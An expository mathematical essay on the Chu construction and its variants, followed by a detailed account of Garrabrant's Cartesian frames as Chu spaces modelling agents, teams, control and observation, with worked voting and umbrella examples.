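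The Chu construction is right adjoint to the inclusion of star-autonomous categories into closed symmetric monoidal categories with a chosen object. Pavlović assumes that all these categories have pullbacks and pushouts. Chu's theorem needs only the pullbacks, but a pullback in Chu(V, k) uses a pushout of states in V.

This property determines Chu(V, k) up to equivalence once we fix which functors to allow. Pavlović mentions a complaint about an earlier version of the theorem, that the setting in which the construction is cofree might be ad hoc even if the construction itself is not. To find where the property comes from, he starts with a more general construction, the comma category of a functor G, whose objects are arrows A → G(X). Chu(V, k) is the case where G sends X to X ⊸ k, and Pavlović derives its cofreeness from a similar property of comma categories. He allows lax functors because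 a functor that preserves structure more strictly need not induce a functor between Chu categories that does the same.

The Chu construction is cofree, but it can add objects even to a category that is already star-autonomous. Let D be such a category, with dualizing object ⊥. A pairing A ⊗ X → ⊥ curries to an arrow from A to X*, so the objects of Chu(D, ⊥) correspond to the arrows of D. If D consists of the truth values 0 < 1, its arrows are 0 → 0, 0 → 1 and 1 → 1, so Chu(D, ⊥) has three objects where D has two. Applying the construction again gives six.

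Hefford and Wilson extend the theorem to categories with a second tensor, ◁, which can be read as "and then". They need coherent arrows

(A ◁ B) ⊗ (C ◁ D) → (A ⊗ C) ◁ (B ⊗ D)

in V, and an associative multiplication k ◁ k → k with a unit. The new operation on Chu objects then combines points with points and states with states:

(A, X) ◁ (B, Y) = (A ◁ B, X ◁ Y).

The dual of A ◁ B ("A and then B") is therefore A* ◁ B*, in the same order. For sets, both tensors can be the ordinary product, with the usual multiplication on K = {0, 1}. The entry of A ◁ B at point (a, b) and state (x, y) is then r(a, x)s(b, y). If E is the 2×2 identity matrix, then E ◁ E is the 4×4 identity matrix, whereas E ⊗ E has only two states and E ⅋ E has only two points.

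If the two tensors of V also share a unit, and k is that unit, the result is a BV-category. These categories are candidate models for BV, a logic that adds "and then" to the conjunction and disjunction of linear logic. Hefford and Wilson prove that this version is also cofree, again assuming pullbacks and pushouts. In Set the shared unit has one element, so all entries of a matrix would be equal. Their physical model replaces Set with a richer category.

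### What the embedding of V keeps

Every V embeds fully in Chu(V, k) by sending A to

T(A) = (A, A ⊸ k, evaluation).

For sets, T(A) is the earlier code with every possible column. T preserves the tensor. A state of T(A) ⊗ T(B) is a pair of agreeing arrows, one from A to B ⊸ k and one from B to A ⊸ k, so they are the two curried forms of one arrow from A ⊗ B to k. The object of states is therefore (A ⊗ B) ⊸ k, as it is for T(A ⊗ B). T also preserves the unit, because T(I) is isomorphic to (I, k).

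The internal hom keeps its points, but its states change.

| | points | states |
|---|---|---|
| T(A ⊸ B) | A ⊸ B | (A ⊸ B) ⊸ k |
| T(A) ⊸ T(B) | A ⊸ B | A ⊗ (B ⊸ k) |

Let A = B = {p, q} and K = {0, 1}. Then T(A) and T(B) are both the 2×4 matrix S. There are four functions from {p, q} to itself, so T(A ⊸ B) has 2⁴ = 16 states. But S ⊸ S has only 2 × 4 = 8 states. Each one applies a test to a function's value at one argument. The two constant tests give the same column at either argument, so only six of the eight columns are distinct.

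| f | f(p) = p | f(p) = q | f(q) = p | f(q) = q | always | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **identity** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **swap** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **both to p** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **both to q** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One of the missing columns is 1, 1, 0, 0, which tests whether f is a bijection. This test requires comparing two values of f, but a state of S ⊸ S depends on only one. De Paiva and Pratt note that there is always a map from T(A ⊸ B) to T(A) ⊸ T(B). Here that map sends each function f to itself, but because of the missing columns, no Chu map in the other direction can do the same.

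The difference fits the idea that in linear logic it matters how many times an input is used. Of the 16 ways to assign p or q to each of the four functions, only six are the forward half of a Chu map from S ⊸ S to S. Two are constant, and the other four evaluate f once, at a fixed argument, and return either the value or its opposite.

T does not preserve products either. A function on {p, q} is a pair of values, so S ⊸ S is isomorphic to the product S & S. This product has 8 states, while T of the product set has 16. T does preserve sums, because it has a right adjoint, the functor that forgets the states.

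Pavlović shows that T preserves the whole star-autonomous structure exactly when k is already a dualizing object in V. For finite-dimensional vector spaces with the scalars as k, the two objects of states in the first table match, and both have dimension 4 when A and B are planes. In Set, T does not even send {0, 1} to the dualizing object ⊥, since T({0, 1}) has four states and ⊥ has one.

### An inequality in place of the equation

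In de Paiva's Dialectica categories, a map only has to satisfy r(a, g(y)) ≤ s(f(a), y). Suppose the table of animals is mapped to the coarser table of birds and mammals by the sorting function f, and the coarser table gains another state, "warm-blooded", with a 1 for both bird and mammal. This column pulls back to three 1s, which is not a column in the table of animals, so f is no longer half of a Chu map. It is still half of a Dialectica map, because g can send "warm-blooded" to "flies", "has feathers" or "lays eggs", since every entry in these columns is at most 1. So f no longer determines g, even though the columns are all different.

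De Paiva and Pratt read the inequality as implication and Chu's equation as equivalence. The implication requires f(a) to have a 1 at y whenever a has a 1 at g(y), but it allows a 0 to become a 1. A Dialectica map therefore need not carry forward a statement that an entry is 0, even if every Chu map does.

Duality also works differently in Dialectica categories. Transposing the matrices reverses the maps but also reverses the inequality, so the entries must be negated as well. Over {0, 1}, negation swaps 0 and 1, so the double dual is the original matrix. Over the chain 0 < m < 1, where the negation of m is 0 and the negation of 0 is 1, the double dual replaces every m by 1. Dialectica categories therefore correspond in general to an intuitionistic form of linear logic, in which a double negation need not cancel. Chu's duality transposes the matrix without changing its entries, so it works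 over any K.

In return, the category V needs less structure. Shulman describes a version of the construction that requires V to have finite products but not pullbacks, because the states of the tensor don't have to satisfy an agreement condition.

The inequality is also useful for comparing a system with its specification. De Paiva and Pratt recount that Brown, Gurr and de Paiva applied it in 1991 to Petri nets, which are diagrams of parallel processes. The maps were simulations of one net by another. To check an error-correcting message handler, they found a map between it and a simpler handler that defined the desired behaviour on error-free messages.

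*Dialectica Categories over Heyting Algebras* (2026) looks for small examples. A finite category with products can't have two different arrows from A to B, because there would then be at least 2ⁿ arrows from A to the product of n copies of B, for every n. The paper therefore works with partial orders, where the construction embeds Heyting algebras in residuated lattices, which are ordered sets with a tensor and a matching implication.

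### How well do Chu spaces fit linear logic?

A proof in multiplicative linear logic gives a family of Chu maps, one for each way of replacing the letters in the formula by Chu spaces. In 1997 Pratt asked whether every sufficiently uniform family comes from a proof. His criterion was dinaturality, which requires the members of a family to be compatible with all Chu maps between the spaces. Consider a family θ of Chu maps from A ⊸ A to A ⊸ A, so that θ turns each Chu map from A to itself into another one. Dinaturality then requires

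h∘θ(g∘h) = θ(h∘g)∘h

for all Chu maps h from A to B and g from B to A.

In the logic, the only normal-form proof of this type sends f to f. Sending f to f∘f also satisfies the equation, but it uses f twice and is not a Chu map in general. For S ⊸ S, it pulls the column "f(p) = p" back to 1, 1, 1, 0, which is not one of the six columns above. De Paiva and Pratt report that Pratt nevertheless found a dinatural family of this type that does not come from a proof, so the answer to his question is no.

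The full completeness theorem that Devarajan and colleagues proved in 1999 avoids such counterexamples by requiring the families to respect relations between Chu spaces, a stronger condition than dinaturality. An attempt in 2000 to extend the theorem to sums and products failed because it lacked a satisfactory normal form for proofs. Hughes and van Glabbeek supplied one in 2003.

### Reuse

Full linear logic has an operator, written !, that marks premises a proof may use any number of times. In a common kind of model, !A has a map to I that discards it and a map to !A ⊗ !A that copies it. It is also cofree, meaning that for any object X with such maps, the maps from X to A correspond to the maps from X to !A that respect discarding and copying.

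For Chu spaces, the copying map sends each point a to (a, a) and, in the backward direction, sends each crossword to its diagonal. A Chu space without repeated columns can therefore be copied and discarded exactly when it contains every constant column and the diagonal of every crossword of the space with itself. E meets neither condition, because it has no constant column and its two crosswords have the constant diagonals 1, 1 and 0, 0. S meets both because it has every column. Among spaces without repeated columns, !E is S, because any space that contains the constant columns has the same maps to E as to S.

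The real line also fails. One of its crosswords is the earlier example of the plane with the points (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3), … removed. The diagonal of this crossword is the real line without 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which is not open.

Barr proved that Chu(V, k) has a ! operator whenever V is locally presentable, a condition on size that Set and many algebraic categories satisfy. The standard existence theorem does not apply directly, because Chu(V, k) is not locally presentable unless V is a partial order.

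*Operator Spaces, Linear Logic and the Heisenberg-Schrödinger Duality of Quantum Theory* (Lindenhovius and Zamdzhiev, 2025) applies Barr's results to operator spaces, which are complex vector spaces with compatible norms on their elements and on matrices of their elements. The paper proves that the category of operator spaces is locally presentable, so the Chu construction with the complex numbers as k gives a model of full linear logic.

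In this model, a quantum system is a pair of spaces of operators, one containing its physical states and the other its observables. The pairing multiplies an operator from each space and takes the trace. The adjointness condition says that changing the state and then measuring (the Schrödinger picture) gives the same result as measuring the original state with a correspondingly changed observable (the Heisenberg picture). The model also contains maps that do not correspond to physical processes, and Lindenhovius and Zamdzhiev do not yet have a convenient description of its ! operator.

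### Proof length

*Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* uses its Chu translation, which assigns each formula an affirmation and a refutation, to show that reusing premises can make proofs exponentially shorter. The test formulas are based on the fact that a graph with k + 1 vertices all joined to each other cannot be coloured with k colours so that joined vertices have different colours. For a graph with n vertices, k is the square root of n, rounded down.

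In classical logic, the test formulas have proofs whose size is polynomial in n. In linear logic, even with a rule that lets proofs ignore premises, every proof has size at least 2^(nᶜ) for large n, where c > 0 is fixed. The formulas do not contain !, and the lower bound holds even if the proofs may use it.

To prove the lower bound, the paper turns a classical linear proof into an intuitionistic one. The affirmation of each formula has an intuitionistic proof whose number of lines is at most proportional to the size of the original proof. For the test formulas, deriving the formula itself from its affirmation adds only polynomially many lines. A short classical linear proof would therefore give an intuitionistic proof with few lines, and earlier work had shown that no such proof exists. Chu's translation keeps the lemmas, whereas the usual translation first removes them all, which can make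 a proof enormously longer.

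## What do Cartesian frames take from this mathematics?

Logicians adopted the Chu construction to model proofs. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrived at the same matrices when he needed to model agents. In his slides, he lists three precursors of his theory: Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges signals with an environment, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. He began a sequence of posts about his own models in October 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He and his colleagues released their paper in September 2021.

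A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a Chu space (A, r, X) whose value set is W. Its points are the agent's options, its states are the ways the environment can be, and r(a, x) is the world that results from option a and state x. A world is an entire history, not a single moment. Garrabrant writes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that "Mathematically, Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces." He chose a new name because he interprets them in terms of agency, which leads to different mathematical questions.

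Garrabrant objected that earlier models of agency take the agent and the environment as basic objects with a fixed flow of inputs and outputs between them, and that they allow only one way of dividing the world into variables. With Cartesian frames, a single set W can carry many frames. For a football match, one frame might have a whole team as its agent, and another might have a single player, whose teammates belong to the environment. The definition of a frame does not include inputs, outputs or time. Garrabrant hopes to derive them from the pattern of entries in the matrix.

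A frame looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs. If each player has a utility function over worlds, replacing each world with its two utilities gives the payoff table. The frame itself contains no utilities, so it describes what an agent could do, but not what the agent will or should do.

### A reading for each operation

Garrabrant keeps the standard definitions of the operations on Chu spaces and interprets each one in terms of agents. He writes ⊕ for the sum and 1 for the tensor unit I. In the following table, A and B are frames over W.

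| item | reading |
|---|---|
| Chu map from A to B | A's agent takes the place of B's agent |
| dual A* | agent and environment change places |
| sum A + B | the agent chooses which of two games to play |
| product A & B | the environment chooses which of two games to play |
| tensor A ⊗ B | the two agents act as a team |
| par A ⅋ B | the two environments act as a team |
| internal hom A ⊸ B | the team B with its member A missing |
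| 0 (no points, one state) | an agent with no options |
| ⊤ (one point, no states) | an agent with no possible environment |
| I (one point, W as states) | a bystander who can only watch |
| ⊥ (W as points, one state) | an agent who picks the world |

Garrabrant calls a Chu map an interface because it lets the agent of one frame interact with the environment of another. Let (f, g) be a Chu map from A = (A, r, X) to B = (B, s, Y). We can build a third frame from the points of A and the states of B, with the entry r(a, g(y)) at a and y. In this frame, when A's agent chooses a and B's environment is in state y, the resulting world is the one that A assigns to a and g(y). By the adjointness condition r(a, g(y)) = s(f(a), y), it is also the world that B assigns to f(a) and y. Two large frames chosen at random usually have no interface between them.

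Transposition swaps the agent's options with the environment's states. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant points out that this may be odd, because a state can stand for either something the environment does or something the agent doesn't know. In the second case, transposition swaps choice with uncertainty. The word "could" expresses choice in "I could take an umbrella" and uncertainty in "it could be raining."

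The same post illustrates the sum with a woman called Rebecca, who can play chess or put her plate on the board and eat lunch. Her options are the chess moves together with the ways of eating lunch. A state of the environment consists of a response to each activity, since she may choose either.

For the product, take one frame in which it rains and another in which the sun shines. In each, the agent either takes an umbrella (u) or does not (n). Each frame has two options and one state. In their product, the environment determines the weather, so an option must specify what the agent does in each case.

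| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | us |
| **never take it** | nr | ns |
| **only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **only in sun** | nr | us |

Each entry is a world, so ur is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains. The product describes an agent who knows the weather before choosing. An agent who chooses without knowing has only the first two rows.

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares the sum, product and tensor using a mining robot and a drilling robot. Each robot normally runs by itself, but an AI supervisor can override it. In the sum, the supervisor decides which robot to take over and then what that robot does. In the product, a human operator decides which robot the supervisor takes over. In the tensor, the supervisor controls both robots at once.

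The states of the tensor can also be interpreted using a team of two agents, Alice with frame A and Bob with frame B. The team's choices are the points (a, b), each combining a choice by Alice with a choice by Bob. Bob is part of Alice's environment, so the rest of the environment must turn each of his choices into a full state for Alice. This is the function v from B to X. Likewise, the rest of the environment must turn each of Alice's choices into a state for Bob, which is the function u from A to Y. The agreement condition requires both descriptions to lead to the same world.

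Garrabrant finds the team reading natural and extends it to the internal hom. If B is a football team and A is one of its players, A ⊸ B is the team with a hole in the shape of that player. Its points are the Chu maps from A to B, which are the ways the player can fit in. Its states are the pairs (a, y), because the environment now has to supply both the missing player's choice and the rest of the match. Garrabrant sees much less intuitive meaning in par, expects to use it rarely, and includes it for completeness.

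*Cartesian Frames Definitions* pairs each of the four units in the table with an operation: 0 with the sum, ⊤ with the product, I with the tensor and ⊥ with par. Combining a frame with a unit under the matching operation leaves the frame unchanged. The readings make this easy to see for the tensor and the sum. A bystander who joins a team adds nothing to what the team can do, and an agent gains nothing from permission to play a game in which it has no options.

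### What an agent can ensure

An agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row of its matrix has all its entries in S, meaning the agent has an option that leads to a world in S whatever the environment does. It can prevent S if some row has no entries in S, and it controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it. For example, if S is the set of worlds where woolly mammoths exist, an agent that controls S can choose whether they exist. Garrabrant uses control in place of outputs.

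An agent who chooses an umbrella without knowing the weather controls {ur, us}, the set of worlds in which it has an umbrella. If the agent knows the weather, it also controls {ur, ns}, the set of worlds in which it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. If we add a third state, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, with the same world m in every row, the agent controls nothing, because it can ensure only sets that contain m and prevent only sets that don't. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, so it can guarantee that it has an umbrella unless a meteor strikes.

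Chu maps carry these guarantees forward:

if there is a Chu map from A to B, then B can ensure every set of worlds that A can ensure.

By van Benthem's result about flow formulas, every Chu map (f, g) carries the ability to ensure S forward: if the row of a lies in S, so does the row of f(a). The result applies because, if we write 1 for each world in S and 0 for every other world, "A can ensure S" becomes "some row contains only ones".

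Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, uses only arrows to prove that if there is a Chu map from A to B, then B can ensure everything A can. Let 1_S be the frame with one point and state set S, where the entry at each state is that state. He compares it to a bystander to whom the environment has promised a world in S. A Chu map from 1_S to A picks out a row of A whose entries all lie in S, so A can ensure S exactly when such a map exists. Composing this map with a Chu map from A to B gives a Chu map from 1_S to B, so B can ensure S too.

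The theorem gives a quick way to rule out Chu maps. The agent who knows the weather can ensure {ur, ns}, and the agent who doesn't know it can't, so there is no Chu map from the frame with four options to the frame with two. There is a Chu map in the other direction. It sends each of the two options to the same option among the four and leaves the states unchanged.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose there are two worlds, 0 and 1, and compare the 2×2 identity matrix E with the 3×3 identity matrix. Every row of either matrix contains both worlds, so each agent can ensure only the whole of W. But there is no Chu map from E to the larger matrix. Such a map would pull each column of the larger matrix back to 10 or 01, so each of that matrix's three points would be the image of exactly one point of E, which has only two. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for deciding whether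 there is a Chu map between two frames, and conjectures that the problem may be NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check).

Garrabrant also reads a Chu map from A to B as a sign that B's agent is at least as strong as A's, since B's agent can copy A's strategies. He complicates this reading with an example in which the world is w₁ only if the agent and the environment both cooperate, and w₀ otherwise.

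| | refuse | cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **refuse** | w₀ | w₀ |
| **cooperate** | w₀ | w₁ |

The 1×1 matrix whose only entry is w₀ gives a smaller frame to compare with this one. A Chu map goes from the large frame to the small one because the column "refuse" is constant, and another goes back because the row "refuse" is constant. By the theorem, the two agents can ensure the same sets, those that contain w₀. But the frames are not equivalent, since w₁ occurs only in the large one. An agent can be "stronger" here by having more options, as in the large frame, or by facing fewer environments, as in the small one.

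Sums and products affect what an agent can ensure in the way their interpretations suggest. An option (a, b) of A & B ensures S exactly when a ensures S in A and b ensures S in B, so the agent in the product can ensure only what can be ensured in both frames. In the sum, the agent can ensure exactly what can be ensured in at least one of the frames, except when one frame has no options and no states. Adding this empty frame to A keeps A's options but removes all its states. If A has any options, each of them then ensures every set, because there is no state in which it could fail.

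The original post also stated that A + B controls exactly what A or B controls. Ramana Kumar refuted this in a comment with two 2×2 matrices, though 1×1 matrices are enough. If the only entry of A is w₀ and the only entry of B is w₁, neither agent controls anything, because each has only one possible outcome. The agent of A + B chooses between the two outcomes, so it controls {w₀}. Garrabrant deleted the claim after Kumar's comment.

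### Three voters

Jack, Kate and Luke vote at the same time on whether to have a party. Garrabrant labels each of the eight possible worlds with the initials of those who vote for the party. Jack has two options, and his environment has four states, one for each way Kate and Luke can vote.

| Jack's vote | neither votes for | Kate votes for | Luke votes for | both vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
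| **for** | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| **against** | nobody | K | L | KL |

Kate's and Luke's frames have the same form. In Kate's, the rows are Kate's votes and the columns are the votes of Jack and Luke.

A state of the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames consists of a function u from Jack's two votes to the four states of Kate's frame and a function v from Kate's two votes to the four states of Jack's. There are 4² = 16 choices for each function, so there are 256 pairs. Only the pairs that satisfy the agreement condition are states, and these are the Chu maps from Jack's frame to the dual of Kate's.

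We can find them by starting with the case where Jack and Kate both vote for the party. The resulting world must contain both J and K, so it is JK or JKL.

Suppose it is JK. Then u sends Jack's vote "for" to the state of Kate's frame where only Jack votes for, and v sends Kate's vote "for" to the state of Jack's frame where only Kate votes for. If Kate votes against while Jack votes for, the state from u gives the world J, so v must send "against" to the state where neither Kate nor Luke votes for. Similarly, if Jack votes against while Kate votes for, the state from v gives the world K, so u must send "against" to the state where neither Jack nor Luke votes for. This fixes both functions, and they also agree when Jack and Kate both vote against.

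If the first world is JKL, the same steps add L to every world. So exactly two of the 256 pairs are Chu maps, and the tensor is this matrix.

| Jack and Kate | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **both for** | JK | JKL |
| **only Jack for** | J | JL |
| **only Kate for** | K | KL |
| **neither for** | nobody | L |

In the crossword picture, moving across a 2×2 grid changes only Kate's vote and moving down changes only Jack's. Luke's vote is therefore the same in all four cells, and there is one grid for each way he can vote.

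The columns of this matrix are the rows of Luke's frame, so

Jack ⊗ Kate ≅ Luke*.

Luke and the team of Jack and Kate are each other's environments. The result depends on worlds that record every vote, not just whether the party takes place.

The example also shows the internal hom at work. By symmetry, Jack ⊗ Luke ≅ Kate*. Since A ⊸ B = (A ⊗ B*)*,

Jack ⊸ (Jack ⊗ Kate) ≅ Jack ⊸ Luke* ≅ (Jack ⊗ Luke)* ≅ Kate.

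The team of Jack and Kate with Jack missing is Kate. Its two points are the two ways Jack can fit into the team, one for each vote Kate can cast. Its four states are the possible combinations of Jack's and Luke's votes.

### Agents who control the same fact

The tensor fails as a model of a team if its members can make contradictory choices. Garrabrant proves the following:

if A can ensure S and B can prevent S, then A ⊗ B has no states.

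Let a be an option of A whose row lies in S, and let b be an option of B whose row has no entries in S. A state (u, v) of A ⊗ B would have to satisfy s(b, u(a)) = r(a, v(b)). The left side is outside S and the right side is in S, so A ⊗ B has no states.

If two agents both control S, their tensor has no states. The tensor of an agent with itself also has no states if the agent controls anything. Garrabrant concludes that the tensor is meant for agents that do not overlap.

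The simplest example is ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ over two worlds, w₀ and w₁. The agent of ⊥ picks the world, so the tensor has four points, one for each pair of picks. A state would need an entry at each point.

| pair of picks | world required by the first agent | world required by the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| (w₀, w₀) | w₀ | w₀ |
| (w₀, w₁) | w₀ | w₁ |
| (w₁, w₀) | w₁ | w₀ |
| (w₁, w₁) | w₁ | w₁ |

Two of the pairs are consistent, but a state must also have an entry at the other two, where no world would satisfy both agents. So ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ has four points and no states. For the same reason, S* ⊗ S* has no states, where S is the 2×4 matrix that contains every column of zeros and ones. One row of S* contains only ones and another only zeros, so the agent of S* controls {1}.

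A tensor can have no states even when neither agent controls anything. For example, the states of the tensor of E with the 3×3 identity matrix are the Chu maps from E to the matrix's transpose. The identity matrix is its own transpose, and there are no Chu maps from E to it.

By duality, A ⅋ B has no points if A's environment can ensure a set of worlds that B's environment can prevent. This happens with Jack and Kate because Luke is in both their environments. Jack's environment can ensure that Luke votes for the party, and Kate's can ensure that he votes against it. Jack ⅋ Kate therefore has no points, though it has 16 states. Garrabrant observes that par becomes trivial like this whenever something outside both agents settles a fact about the world. Most simple examples involve small agents in a large environment, which suits the tensor but not par.

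If Jack and Kate are the only voters, each is the other's whole environment, and there are four possible worlds. The tensor has four points and one state, so it is ⊥, a team that decides everything. Par does have a point here, but only one, and it has four states, so it is I, the bystander. Even in this case, par does not describe two agents who combine their powers.

### Duplicate options and states

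Garrabrant treats two frames as equivalent if merging equal rows and equal columns turns them into isomorphic matrices. The tensor preserves this equivalence. If a and a′ have equal rows in A, then r(a, v(b)) = r(a′, v(b)) for every state (u, v) and every b, so (a, b) and (a′, b) have equal rows in A ⊗ B. If two states of A have equal columns, replacing one by the other in v leaves every entry unchanged, so it only duplicates a column. Barr merges equal rows after taking the tensor, whereas Garrabrant leaves them in place and treats the merged and unmerged results as equivalent. Under his definition, E ⊗ E is equivalent to E, and ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ is equivalent to ⊤.

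### Observation as a product

Garrabrant replaces inputs with the ability to make a choice depend on a fact. An agent can observe S if, for any two options a and b, it has a conditional option that leads to the same world as a whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same world as b whenever it isn't. The agent who knows the weather can observe whether it rains. For example, given the options "always take an umbrella" and "never take an umbrella", it also has the conditional option "take an umbrella only if it rains". An agent with only the first two options can't observe whether it rains.

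The product gives an equivalent definition of observability. An agent can observe S exactly when its frame is equivalent to a product C & D in which all the worlds of C are in S and all the worlds of D are outside S. The "if" direction is immediate because the options of C & D are pairs. To follow (c, d) inside S and (c′, d′) outside it, the agent chooses (c, d′).

For the other direction, suppose the agent has at least one option and can observe S. Then no column contains both a world in S and a world outside S. Suppose option a led to S at the state x and option b did not. Because the agent can observe S, it has a conditional option c that follows b inside S and a outside it. If c led to S at x, it would give the same world as b, which is outside S. If c did not lead to S at x, it would give the same world as a, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions.

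The columns therefore fall into two groups, those inside S and those outside. Let C keep all the options but only the columns inside S, and let D keep all the options but only the columns outside S. The product C & D has the original columns. Its row at (a, b) is the row of the conditional option that follows a inside S and b outside it, which the agent already had, so the product adds only duplicate rows. In the umbrella example, the frame splits into the rain frame and the sun frame.

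An agent with at least one possible environment can't both control and observe the same set S. If it controls S, one row lies entirely in S and another entirely outside, so every column contains worlds inside and outside S. But if it observes S, no column contains both.

The units I and ⊥ are the extreme cases. The agent of I, the bystander, has only one option, which serves as every conditional option, so it can observe every set of worlds and controls none. The agent of ⊥ controls every set except ∅ and W, so it can observe only those two. Garrabrant accepts that it may seem strange to say that a powerless agent can observe everything and an all-powerful one almost nothing. He replies that in a theory built on choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can make its choices depend on.

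## What do Cartesian frames leave out, and does it matter?

Garrabrant uses only a small part of the theory of Chu spaces. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, he notes that the tensor makes them a star-autonomous category, then sets the wider theory aside, "only because my time and my familiarity with category theory are limited". He says the connections are not unimportant and refers readers to nLab. He has also said that someone more proficient in category theory could make his framework much better by rewriting it from the ground up.

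*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, which collects the main definitions of the sequence, includes the standard operations on Chu spaces, as well as functors between frames over different sets of worlds. It leaves out base categories other than sets, the ! operator for reuse, and codes for groups and topological spaces. Only some of these omissions significantly affect what the theory can express about agents.

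### Preservation, reuse and universality

Garrabrant proves directly, without van Benthem's theorem, that Chu maps carry guarantees forward. The theorem adds that a first-order statement passes forward along every Chu map only if it is equivalent to a flow formula. "The agent controls S" is a flow formula because it means that some row lies inside S and some row lies outside it. "The agent can observe S" starts with "for any two options", a universal quantifier over points, which flow formulas don't allow.

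A Chu map from A to B guarantees that B's agent controls at least as much as A's, but it doesn't determine which of them observes more. Over the worlds 0 and 1, there is a Chu map from I to ⊥, even though the agent of I, a bystander, can observe {1} and the agent of ⊥ can't. Observation doesn't pass backward either, because there is a Chu map from the agent who doesn't know the weather to the agent who does.

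The ! operator would model an agent that one can copy and discard. Discarding requires a Chu map from !A to I. The map's backward function must send each world w to a state of !A in which w results whatever the agent does. Every row of !A therefore contains every world, so its agent can ensure no set of worlds except W itself. If there are at least two worlds and !A has any options, its agent controls nothing. A theory of what agents can control therefore loses little by leaving this operator out.

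Pratt's embeddings represent every group as a frame over eight worlds. Classifying all such frames would therefore also classify all groups, which is a reason not to expect a classification. Garrabrant conjectured that deciding whether there is a Chu map between two frames is NP-complete, but this doesn't follow from the embeddings. Graphs embed fully in the frames over four worlds, and deciding whether one graph has a homomorphism to another is NP-complete. However, the frame that represents a graph with n vertices has at least 2ⁿ states, so writing it down takes exponential time.

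### Changing the set of worlds

Garrabrant often wants to describe the same situation in more or less detail. Let W be a set of detailed worlds, V a set of coarser ones, and p the function that sends each detailed world to its coarse description. If we replace each entry w of a frame (A, r, X) over W with p(w), we get a frame (A, p∘r, X) over V with the same options and states. A Chu map between two frames over W is also a Chu map between the corresponding frames over V, because applying p to both sides of the adjointness condition keeps them equal. So p gives a functor from frames over W to frames over V.

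Garrabrant defines this functor directly, but it also comes from Pavlović's theorem about functors into a Chu category. With Set as the base category, V as the chosen object, and F sending each frame over W to its set of options, the theorem requires a function from F(⊥) to V. The options of ⊥ are the worlds in W, so this can be any function p from W to V. The resulting functor sends A to p(A), the frame with options F(A), states F(A*) and entries p(r(a, x)). The theorem also gives an arrow from p(A) ⊗ p(B) to p(A ⊗ B), which need not be an isomorphism.

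Sums and products cause no trouble. Their matrices only copy entries from A and B, so it makes no difference whether we apply p before or after combining the frames. The states of a tensor, however, depend on which entries are equal. With B = (B, s, Y), the states of the two tensors are the pairs (u, v) that satisfy the following conditions for all a and b:

- for A ⊗ B, s(b, u(a)) = r(a, v(b));
- for p(A) ⊗ p(B), p(s(b, u(a))) = p(r(a, v(b))).

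Any pair that meets the condition for A ⊗ B also meets the condition for p(A) ⊗ p(B). The comparison map

p(A) ⊗ p(B) → p(A ⊗ B)

leaves the points (a, b) unchanged, and its backward function includes the states of p(A ⊗ B) among those of p(A) ⊗ p(B). Both matrices have the entry p(r(a, v(b))) at such a state, so this is a Chu map. If p never sends two worlds to the same place, the two conditions are equivalent and the map is an isomorphism. Otherwise p(A) ⊗ p(B) may have extra states, in which the two descriptions agree only because p has erased the difference between them.

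Since Chu maps carry guarantees forward, the team p(A ⊗ B) can ensure everything that p(A) ⊗ p(B) can. The reverse can fail, so someone who simplifies the agents' descriptions before combining them may underestimate the team.

### A majority vote

Garrabrant shows the failure with Jack, Kate and Luke. Their full votes gave a tensor with two states, one for each way Luke can vote. Suppose the party takes place if at least two of them vote for it, and let V record only whether it does. Jack's frame becomes this matrix.

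| Jack's vote | neither votes for | Kate votes for | Luke votes for | both vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **against** | no | no | no | yes |

Only three columns are different: there is no party, Jack's vote decides, or there is a party. Kate's frame has the same form.

For the tensor of the two coarse frames, every line of a 2×2 crossword must be one of these columns, so changing a vote from "for" to "against" can never change an entry from "no" to "yes". Of the 256 pairs of functions, 18 now satisfy the agreement condition, up from two. Merging duplicates leaves six states.

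| Jack and Kate | never | both needed | Kate decides | Jack decides | one is enough | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **both for** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Jack for** | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Kate for** | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **neither for** | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Luke's vote accounts for two of the states, "both needed" (he votes against) and "one is enough" (he votes for). The other four are new. To get "never", for example, let u and v always return the state in which the other two people vote against the party. When Jack and Kate both vote for it, Jack's frame gives the world J and Kate's gives the world K. These worlds contradict each other, but p sends both to "no".

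The extra states change what the team can do. Under majority rule, Jack and Kate together control whether the party happens, since two votes for it guarantee a party and two against it prevent one. In the six-column matrix, every row contains both a "yes" and a "no", so the team can neither guarantee a party nor prevent one.

The six-column matrix is correct for a different voting rule. Garrabrant imagines that a coin is flipped after the vote. On heads the majority wins, and on tails one randomly chosen voter becomes dictator. Jack's coarse frame has the same three columns as before, but now all six states of the tensor can occur. "Never", for example, is the case in which Luke is dictator and votes against. The coarse frames of Jack and Kate don't record which voting rule produced them, and the tensor includes every way each agent could fit into the other's environment.

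What a single agent can guarantee does not depend on the level of detail, since p(A) can ensure a set T exactly when A can ensure the set of worlds that p sends into T. But the level of detail does affect what the agent can observe. In a simplified version of an example by Garrabrant, an AI receives a number and must say whether it is prime. It can always say "prime", always say "not prime", or work out the answer, which heats its processor, and then reply correctly or incorrectly.

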